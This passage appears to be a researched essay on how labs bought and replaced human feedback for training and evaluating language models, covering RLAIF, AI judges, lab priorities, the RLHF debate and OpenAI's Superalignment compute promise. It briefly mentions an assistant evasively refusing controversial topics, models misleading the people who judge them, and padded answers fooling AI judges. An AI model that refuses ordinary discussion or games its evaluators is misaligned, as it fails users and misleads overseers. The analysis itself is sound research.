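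The reward model was a reasonable substitute for a human rater. In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the raters whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other raters. Choosing a version by its reward model score risks favoring habits that the reward model scores too highly.

OpenAI also told raters to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge, though some used a translation service for simple requests in other languages. The paper does not connect this rule with cost either. Hiring a specialist for every subject would have been expensive, but the rule also kept out bad labels. It left the model with the least human feedback on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

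Small samples limited what OpenAI could learn from human evaluation. Raters answered yes-or-no questions about each output, and for some questions OpenAI combined results from models of different sizes because the dataset was small. Categories such as violent content came up too rarely to show significant differences between models. By a calculation like the one above, a lab would need about 4,700 outputs from each of two models to show that the rate of violent content had fallen from 1% to 0.5%.

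Some gaps in the data had causes other than cost. OpenAI stopped asking raters whether outputs were potentially harmful because they had to speculate about how someone might use the outputs.

### AI labels for training

Labels for training cost more than evaluation. On Latent Space, Lambert estimated that Meta had spent $6–8 million on preference data for Llama 2, an amount he considered comparable to the cost of compute.

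Anthropic had a language model do some of the labelling. The company's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Changing that objective would have been delayed by the need to collect new human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) lists avoiding this delay among its aims, along with making the assistant less evasive and its rules easier to understand.

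Anthropic's method had a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a model trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better followed a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Roughly ten principles replaced the human labels for harmlessness, while RLHF typically used tens of thousands of labels.

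Constitutional AI replaced only some of the human labels used in training, and crowdworkers still compared the finished models. They preferred the new assistant to models trained on human harmlessness labels. Anthropic had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured a method designed to remove evasiveness.

Anthropic had mixed AI and human labels, so its experiment did not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google tested this by training one model on AI labels and another on human labels. To label a pair of responses, they had PaLM 2 explain which was better and then answer "1" or "2". They used the probabilities of the two answers as the label, for example 0.6 to 0.4. They did this with the pair in both orders and averaged the results.

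Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) worked about as well as RLHF. People preferred its summaries to a supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF, and showed no preference between the two in a direct comparison. On prompts meant to provoke harm, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. Both methods made summaries longer, and adjusting for length lowered the win rates to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF.

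Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, about an eleventh of the $0.67 they estimated for a human label. For the AI label, they assumed two passes through GPT-4, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the experiments used PaLM 2 and the estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the AI labelling.

RLAIF used AI labels instead of human ones for training, but the team still collected about 18,000 human ratings for evaluation. They also needed existing human comparisons to find a good prompt for the AI labeller. One better prompt raised the labeller's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of the model trained with the original prompt 59% of the time.

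### Simulated raters, AI judges and volunteers

AlpacaFarm replaced human training labels and human evaluation with simulated ones while researchers were developing a method, so they could wait to pay for human feedback until they knew what worked. Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to OpenAI's models. For training, they reversed a quarter of the judgments at random to imitate the inconsistency of real raters. The simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000, compared with $300 for crowdworkers, and the paper describes them as 45 times cheaper in one place and 50 times in another. The simulated raters used for evaluation cost $12 per 1,000 judgments. They agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did.

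The random errors were useful because they helped the simulation reproduce the over-optimization seen in training on human labels. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce it, although they agreed with people just as well. They made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results. The full simulation ranked the methods almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the models the team had trained itself.

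Simulated labels were less suitable than human labels for training a model to release. People preferred the model to Davinci-003 55% of the time after PPO on human labels, 50% after PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 43% after PPO on the noisy labels, which was no better than the 44% before PPO.

AlpacaEval, which uses a similar AI judge, replaced only human evaluation. According to Interconnects' *Evaluations*, a run cost $5 to $15, while even AI2, the research institute where Lambert worked, could not afford human tests of every model. Lambert thought that much RLHF work was overfitting to such benchmarks because those were the tools researchers had. If he was right, the price of human evaluation affected what open projects optimised for as well as how they evaluated their models.

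MT-Bench also replaced human work only in evaluation. It has 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Leaving out ties slightly overstates GPT-4's agreement with people, because the team counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

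GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. An AI judge was therefore least reliable for small improvements, which are also the most expensive to detect with human evaluation.

The same researchers launched Chatbot Arena, where unpaid members of the public evaluate models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or against both. The site then reveals the names and calculates ratings from the votes, using methods that include the Bradley–Terry model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes, which would have cost over $300,000 at $1.30 each. The total had passed 3 million by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared.

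Arena replaced paid raters with votes from unpaid visitors. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but a lab can't choose the visitors or their questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have risen, which would also make it harder to compare votes from different years.

| Substitute | Who supplied the training labels? | Who evaluated the models? |
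|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Crowdworkers |
| RLAIF | AI | Paid raters |
| AlpacaFarm | AI during development | AI during development |
| AlpacaEval | Not replaced | AI |
| MT-Bench | Not replaced | AI |
| Chatbot Arena | Not replaced | Unpaid visitors |

### Confident answers and long answers

Human evaluation can be misleading if raters lack time or expertise. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. They then paid about 70 crowdworkers roughly $15 an hour to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. In automatic tests of knowledge and coding, however, models trained on broad collections of ChatGPT's answers did no better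 than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much like ChatGPT. Its answer sounded authoritative but was completely wrong. The team had already left out coding prompts because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings.

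Gudibande and colleagues added automatic tests of particular abilities to their human evaluation. On these tests, a model trained on 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT improved at similar questions, but models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly did not. Tests like these are cheap, but they cover only questions with known answers. For open-ended work, a lab still needs raters who can spot a confident mistake, and such raters cost more.

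Length misleads both people and AI judges. In AlpacaFarm, people gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55% to 53%. Dubois and colleagues thought this was probably because they had limited ChatGPT to 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, which had no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that estimates the AI judge's preferences at equal length, much as Stiennon's team had done for human raters. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. However, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length the researchers requested.

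### Other biases of AI judges

Zheng and colleagues tested several other ways in which an AI judge can go wrong:

| Problem | What they found | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Position | With two similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its choice in 65% of cases after a swap, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24% | Judge both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match |
| Padding | Repeating a list in other words fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time | Control for length |
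| Own answers | GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher | Use judges from several model families |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases | Supply a reference answer, which cut this to 3 of 20 |

The evidence that LLM judges favour their own answers was weak, and the team did not claim to have established this bias. The correction for it comes from later work. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human raters more closely than one large judge did.

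GPT-4 misgraded answers to some math problems that it could solve when it saw them alone, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Telling it to solve each problem first reduced the failures only to 6 of 20, because it often copied the mistake into its own solution.

Corrections make AI judges more expensive, but they still cost much less than people. Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of calls. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, either sending the comparison to a person or declaring a tie. Developers may also cut long answers to the length of the shorter one plus 20%.

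Some of these biases have lasted. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and elaborate formatting sway both AI judges and people, so switching between them would not remove the problem.

### How reliable are AI judges now?

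AI judges do well on tasks with a clear right answer. For *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two researchers scored 102 pairs of records on whether both records described the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7's scores correlated with theirs at 0.92.

More subjective questions are harder for AI judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people on questions about culture. On how well an answer did its task, the judges agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other, but this fell to 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria.

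An AI judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so careless work does not explain the gap, and a judge 64 times larger did not close it. Because the two groups disagreed with each other, a more capable judge could not agree with both.

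For some purposes, an AI judge may now be a better substitute for experts than cheap human raters are. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.65 when judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while crowdworkers scored −0.35. Both the AI judges and the crowdworkers did worse than chance on fluency.

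High average agreement between AI judges and people can also hide problems. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label and compare the AI judge with that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that this often makes AI judges seem to match or surpass people on items where the people disagreed. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater each, so OpenAI could not have checked whether people disagreed on them.

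### What people still evaluate

Labs and other developers still need human evaluators in fields where mistakes are serious and few people can recognise them. According to *Metric Match* (2026), an oncologist can charge up to $500 an hour to label outputs. At that rate, if each comparison took ten minutes, the 780 comparisons needed to detect a win rate of 55% would cost $65,000. Experts can spend less time if they write the grading criteria and a model applies them, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes as current practice in some health settings.

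The possible savings vary by field. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites one study in which AI judges cut evaluation time by 96% compared with clinical experts. In another, on software engineering, AI could replace only 9% to 33% of the human labelling without a significant change in agreement, and only if people handled the cases where the model's confidence was low.

Volunteers still judge work that is hard to score automatically. *DSArena* (2026) extends Chatbot Arena's blind voting to full data science reports, and similar sites cover code completion and scientific questions.

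People also check the AI judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method in which an AI judge labels a large set of outputs and people label a small part of it. Suppose the judge prefers a new model in 58% of 50,000 comparisons. People also judge 1,000 of these, and in that sample the AI judge prefers the new model in 57% of comparisons and people prefer it in 53%. Subtracting the four-point difference from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

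The amount this saves depends on how often the AI judge and human raters agree. For a win rate near 50%, a single human judgment has a variance of 0.25. The correction uses the difference between the human and AI verdicts, whose variance is roughly the share of comparisons on which they disagree. At 85% agreement, this variance is 0.15, so the lab needs about 2,900 human comparisons instead of 4,900 to detect a 52% win rate. At 75% agreement, it is 0.25, and the simple correction saves nothing. This fits the finding of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that a corrected AI judge beats human evaluation alone only under certain conditions.

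GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time on closely matched models. At that rate, giving GPT-4's verdicts less weight would still reduce the number of human comparisons needed by about 16%, to roughly 4,100, but small improvements would remain expensive to confirm.

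## Which projects did the labs put first, and why?

In 2022, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project was instruction following. Schulman called it the "flagship RL effort" when he spoke to Patel in May 2024, and explained that OpenAI was putting the instruction-following models into production. ChatGPT grew out of a separate branch of research. He said people at the company forgot about that branch for a while, months before ChatGPT's release.

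Schulman was comparing projects that used reinforcement learning. Codex had learned by predicting the next token, so his remark doesn't show that instruction following took priority over code. Ranking the two would require other evidence, such as staff, compute and product releases.

### How chat grew out of WebGPT

GPT-2 had not fully convinced Schulman to work on language models, and he moved his team onto them only after GPT-3. The team's work on chat began with WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. After the first version, the team decided that the next one should hold a conversation, because people who ask a question usually want to ask a follow-up, and an ambiguous question calls for a clarifying one.

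Google had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman remembered them as mostly for fun, good at playing a character but less useful for work like reorganising someone's code. His team built its assistant on GPT-3.5 and soon noticed it was good at helping with code. The assistant could also browse the web, but the team put less weight on browsing once they saw how much the model already knew. They let friends and family use the assistant and began to think about a public release.

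GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI fine-tuned its first versions with data and software from the instruction-following project. The results excited everyone, Schulman said, although the models hallucinated and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". The excitement drew attention away from chat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the same reaction in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that whenever the company has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one.

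The chat group kept working, and OpenAI eventually mixed the instruction and chat datasets to combine their strengths. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the neglect and the merger together lasted less than four months.

Schulman thought the chat models had a better sense of what they could not do than instruction models did, and that raters found the chat task easier to understand. An instruction model had to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", which he considered a poorly defined task for both the model and the person labelling its outputs. If a prompt is half a story, for example, the rater has to decide whether the user wants the other half or comments on the first. A conversation has turns, and most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should answer. Schulman said this gave the model a more coherent personality, though he offered no figures on how much more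 raters agreed.

According to Techyes (2024), the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding until Schulman argued for keeping it general. Some people wanted to delay the release until GPT-4 was ready. The team regarded chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedent, and Meta had just withdrawn its Galactica model after it generated false research.

Early use of ChatGPT was not encouraging. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had to pay its 200 or so testers to use it before release. He expected GPT-4 to be the success and saw the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the serving infrastructure working first. OpenAI's leaders also went ahead partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing its own chatbot, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023.

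After the product had succeeded, Schulman and Brockman both said that the company had underrated its most important release. This part of their accounts is easier to believe because they could easily have told a more flattering story.

### Authors, staff and products

The Codex paper has 58 authors, nearly three times as many as the InstructGPT paper's 20. These counts don't show how much time OpenAI put into each project, because someone who worked on a paper for a year counts the same as someone who worked on it for a week.

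The two author lists also follow different conventions. Ouyang and colleagues mark nine of the 20 as primary authors. The Codex list includes senior managers such as Brockman and Mira Murati, policy researchers, and people who had left for Anthropic by the time the paper appeared. It also includes Evan Morikawa, who was the first engineering manager of the ChatGPT group, according to Gergely in *Inside OpenAI*.

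Counting WebGPT, which was also a human feedback project, changes the ratio. Five of its 18 authors also worked on InstructGPT, so the two papers have 33 different authors. Ten of those 33 also appear on the Codex paper, including Jan Leike, who led the Alignment team. At a company of this size, the same people often worked on both code and human feedback, and nobody has published how they divided their time.

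Other measures are no more decisive:

| Measure | Instructions and chat | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 20 on InstructGPT, or 33 with WebGPT | 58 on Codex |
| Compute for the finished model | 65 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT | 83 by the usual rule for Codex, "hundreds" in the paper |
| Contractors | About 40 for InstructGPT | About 400 programmers by January 2023 |
| First release | InstructGPT in beta, January 2021 | GitHub Copilot preview, June 2021 |
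| Wider release | Default models on the API, January 2022 | Copilot on general sale, June 2022 |

The contractor figures come from different dates, and by January 2023 OpenAI also had several hundred contractors who were not programmers. The programmers' work may have gone into ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as into models for code. The comparison is therefore rough, but the table suggests that OpenAI worked on instruction following and code in parallel and gave code at least as many resources. Instruction following came first in the narrower sense that it was the project for which OpenAI used reinforcement learning on its production models.

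Both lines of work were small parts of OpenAI's research. In the summer of 2022, roughly 100 of its researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, though people on different teams often worked together. Most training compute still went to pretraining. Schulman told Patel that the ratio was "pretty lopsided" even in 2024, and he expected post-training's share to grow because it had brought large gains. Patel mentioned that the then-current GPT-4 was rated about 100 Elo points above the original, so it would win about 64% of comparisons between the two. Schulman credited most of that gain to post-training.

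### Anthropic and DeepMind: assistants as research

Anthropic chose an assistant as its main research subject before it had a product. Its December 2021 paper proposed using a helpful, honest and harmless general language assistant as a testbed for alignment. Bai, Jones and colleagues then built one, which they described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022).

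Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which gave Anthropic examples of what to train against. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic later retrained its models about once a week on fresh comparisons to keep the reward model current as the policy changed.

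The training lowered small models' scores on standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters kept or improved theirs. It also made models already fine-tuned on Python better at programming. A lab with large enough models could therefore make them more helpful without making them worse at programming, although it still had to divide its staff and chips between the two goals.

DeepMind published AlphaCode in February 2022 and Sparrow in September. Sparrow was a dialogue agent that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Like WebGPT, it could search the web and quote evidence. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in a separate task they tried to trick the agent into breaking one of 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. DeepMind trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule violations.

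Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported by its evidence. When they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model for making dialogue agents safer and more useful, and did not release it. The Sparrow paper has more than 30 authors, and the AlphaCode paper has 26. Ranking projects by author count would put dialogue first at DeepMind and code first at OpenAI, but author counts are weak evidence of a lab's priorities.

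### Google and Meta: from conversations to a million comparisons

Google worked on instruction following (FLAN) and conversation (LaMDA) separately, even though the two projects shared a base model. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) collected conversations from crowdworkers for LaMDA, using 6,400 to improve quality (whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting), 8,000 for safety and 4,000 for groundedness (agreement with outside sources).

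Google trained LaMDA both to write replies and to score them, without reinforcement learning. The model wrote several candidates, discarded those with low safety scores and returned the highest-ranked of the rest, much like best-of-n sampling. Google offered only limited public access to it in 2022. In December of that year, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Google therefore lacked the customer prompts that OpenAI was collecting, even though it had an early chatbot and a strong instruction-tuning programme.

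Meta published later and collected many more human judgments. In *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (July 2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues report 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 comparisons per demonstration.

Many of the researchers at first preferred demonstrations, because a written answer gives a model much more detail to learn from than a choice between two answers. They changed their minds during the project. Large public sets of demonstrations were too uneven, and a few thousand carefully written ones worked better. Once the model had trained on tens of thousands, its own answers were often as good as the raters'. More demonstrations would then have taught it little, so Meta moved the raters to comparing answers.

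The Llama 2 paper concludes that reinforcement learning was highly effective for its cost and time. Part of its argument is that raters vary in how well they write, so a model that imitates all their answers also learns from the poor ones, and it is limited by the skill of even the best writer. But people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written either. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used each improved model to write the answers for the next batch, so raters were soon choosing between answers better than most of them would have written.

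This is a believable explanation from a team that had tried both methods, but the paper does not compare their costs directly: it gives no prices, and Meta did not train a second model on demonstrations costing as much as its comparisons. Lambert's estimate of $6–8 million for the preference data is roughly $4.20 to $5.60 per comparison. Pretraining the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5–6.6 million at an illustrative $1.50 to $2 an hour. These rough figures fit his view that the preference data cost about as much as the compute.

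| Lab and project | Main human data | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings | Make models act on users' intentions |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant | 86,000 comparisons in the first round | Study alignment in a useful assistant |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | Choices between replies, and judgments on 23 rules | Make dialogue safer and better supported |
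| Google, LaMDA | 18,400 labelled conversations | Improve quality, safety and groundedness |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons | Release an open chat model that people prefer |

The units differ, since one ranking yields several comparisons and one conversation contains many turns. Raters still spent most of their effort judging outputs. Google was the only one of the five labs that didn't use reinforcement learning.

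### Customers, safety or ease of measurement?

Customer demand explains OpenAI's emphasis on instruction following well. Its paying customers found GPT-3 hard to prompt, and Schulman gave production use as the reason for the project's status. Demand explains the work on chat much less well. When contractors sorted the API prompts in InstructGPT's reward model data, Ouyang and colleagues found that chat came fourth at 8.4%, behind text generation (45.6%), open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%).

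The figures come from people who had signed up for a text-completion service and were trying it on a test page. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' finished applications, and it capped each user at 200 prompts. The public might already have wanted a chatbot, but OpenAI had no product from which it could have learned this. A lab can use customer data to improve what it already sells, but the data was a poor guide to demand for something most customers had not seen.

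Anthropic and DeepMind also invested in RLHF in 2022 without selling an assistant, so demand can't be the whole explanation. Safety research better explains the method's origins. Paul Christiano, who began OpenAI's work on human feedback, recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that he wanted to train AI systems on people's considered evaluations of the systems' actions. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such evaluations were too expensive to be practical. When he joined OpenAI full-time that year, he considered starting with artificial feedback to show that a modest amount would be enough, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

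Progress on language was slow. Christiano and Alec Radford tried an early prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and later led a larger team, whose first language project appeared in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved its summarisation work until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying the work to products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT.

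Three labs used RLHF for assistants in 2022 partly because people from one small research group had gone to work at all three. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Irving was a senior author on Sparrow. The labs' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it would be if each had found it separately.

Some projects fit the idea that labs started with what was easiest to measure. FLAN used datasets that came with answers, and AlphaCode used contest problems that came with tests. But if ease of measurement had decided OpenAI's priorities, the company would have made code its main reinforcement learning project, because running tests is far cheaper than paying raters. The models of the time seldom passed every test, though, which would have made them harder to train this way.

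Schulman's point about raters may help to explain why OpenAI's chat models overtook its instruction models, but Anthropic's experience complicates it. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons between chat replies, while InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic had screened its workers less, so the difference may have come from the people and not the task. Still, the result suggests that a familiar format doesn't make raters agree unless they are carefully selected.

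Researchers probably developed RLHF early enough for it to be useful because of their safety aims, and OpenAI applied it to instruction models first to meet customers' needs. Ease of measurement influenced details such as what raters saw and which tasks each project chose. OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing, but in 2022 they left many decisions about research directions to the researchers, so some of what looks like company strategy may only reflect what individual researchers wanted to work on.

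### Did RLHF mainly speed up commercial AI?

The success of ChatGPT started an argument about whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF. Critics argued that RLHF had made language models easier to sell and had drawn money into a race to build more powerful ones. Christiano published his defence of the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched.

He argued that researchers can't do much about the harder problems of alignment until they have tried the basic solutions. They have to build a system that learns from human judgments to see how it fails, for example by misleading the people who judge it. Later proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same components. A field that refused to work on anything commercially useful would also learn little about making its ideas work in practice.

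He thought the commercial effect was small, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and companies would eventually have adopted RLHF no matter who developed it. He thought avoiding RLHF would have temporarily hidden what models could do and made the later change more sudden. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

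Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a much better base model than GPT-3. He thought the free, convenient chat interface and the public's ignorance of how far models had come both mattered more than RLHF. He also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

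Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about investment than their opening exchange suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that and guessed that such an increase could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. His estimate for the whole ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. Habryka replied that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into advanced AI and might count three to five times as much. If the effect grows in proportion, one or two weeks would become three to ten. Habryka also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to competition between labs, which an average could understate.

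Their main disagreement was whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had supervised training and text-davinci-003 had reinforcement learning, but the second may also have had newer data, so comparing these two API models doesn't settle the question. Another commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile replies had caused alarm in February 2023, as an example of a product without RLHF, based on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

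Schulman's later interview is better evidence, and it partly supports each side. He told Patel that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close" to ChatGPT by fine-tuning it, but not with one round of training on human-written answers, because models struggle to fit even good answers perfectly. The outsider would have needed either reinforcement learning or several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs. Habryka was therefore right that plain imitation would not have been enough, but reinforcement learning was not the only way, as Christiano had argued.

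The order of the releases supports Christiano's view of the public's reaction. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, a few days before ChatGPT, and it caused much less excitement. Schulman thought that model with a chat interface would also have come fairly close to ChatGPT, although it was better at writing poetry than at recognising its limits. ChatGPT was free and needed no programming, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. RLHF helped make ChatGPT good enough, but the way OpenAI offered it probably caused most of the sudden rise in attention.

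This does not show that the research was good for safety overall. One commenter argued that the safety researchers either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something earlier has its own good and bad effects, which have to be weighed against each other. The balance depends mostly on how much alignment research gained from the extra years with RLHF, which neither side quantified.

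### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said RLHF would not be enough for this because it relies on people's ability to supervise a model. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

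OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions.

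Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had said much the same in public. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

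Nobody had defined the promise, which was part of the trouble. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The total used to calculate the 20% also mattered. If OpenAI's compute had tripled within a year, 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 would have been less than 7% of the new total.

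Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the team's actual share was around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That is far less than the first two readings require. It could fit the third, in which most of the compute would come in the final year, but OpenAI closed the team long before then.

OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment covered safety work across the company over several years and had never been for a single team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it says that many teams would contribute. However, it also ties the 20% to superintelligence and describes the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional work. Counting that work towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

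The episode shows that OpenAI could announce one allocation and settle on another in its quarterly meetings, and outsiders learned of the difference only because people left the company. But it concerns 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divided its chips when it was building Codex and InstructGPT. OpenAI's more recent statements are harder to check because they contain no percentages. In a 2026 Stratechery interview about the company's Astra model, for example, Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment".

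## How should a fixed labelling budget have been split?

Early labs bought both demonstrations and comparisons without running a controlled test of how much to spend on each. Stiennon and colleagues left that experiment to future work, and university researchers have since run it on much smaller models.

### Preference training without a reward model

Most of the later experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, where π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

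r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The reward model's pairwise loss therefore becomes a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

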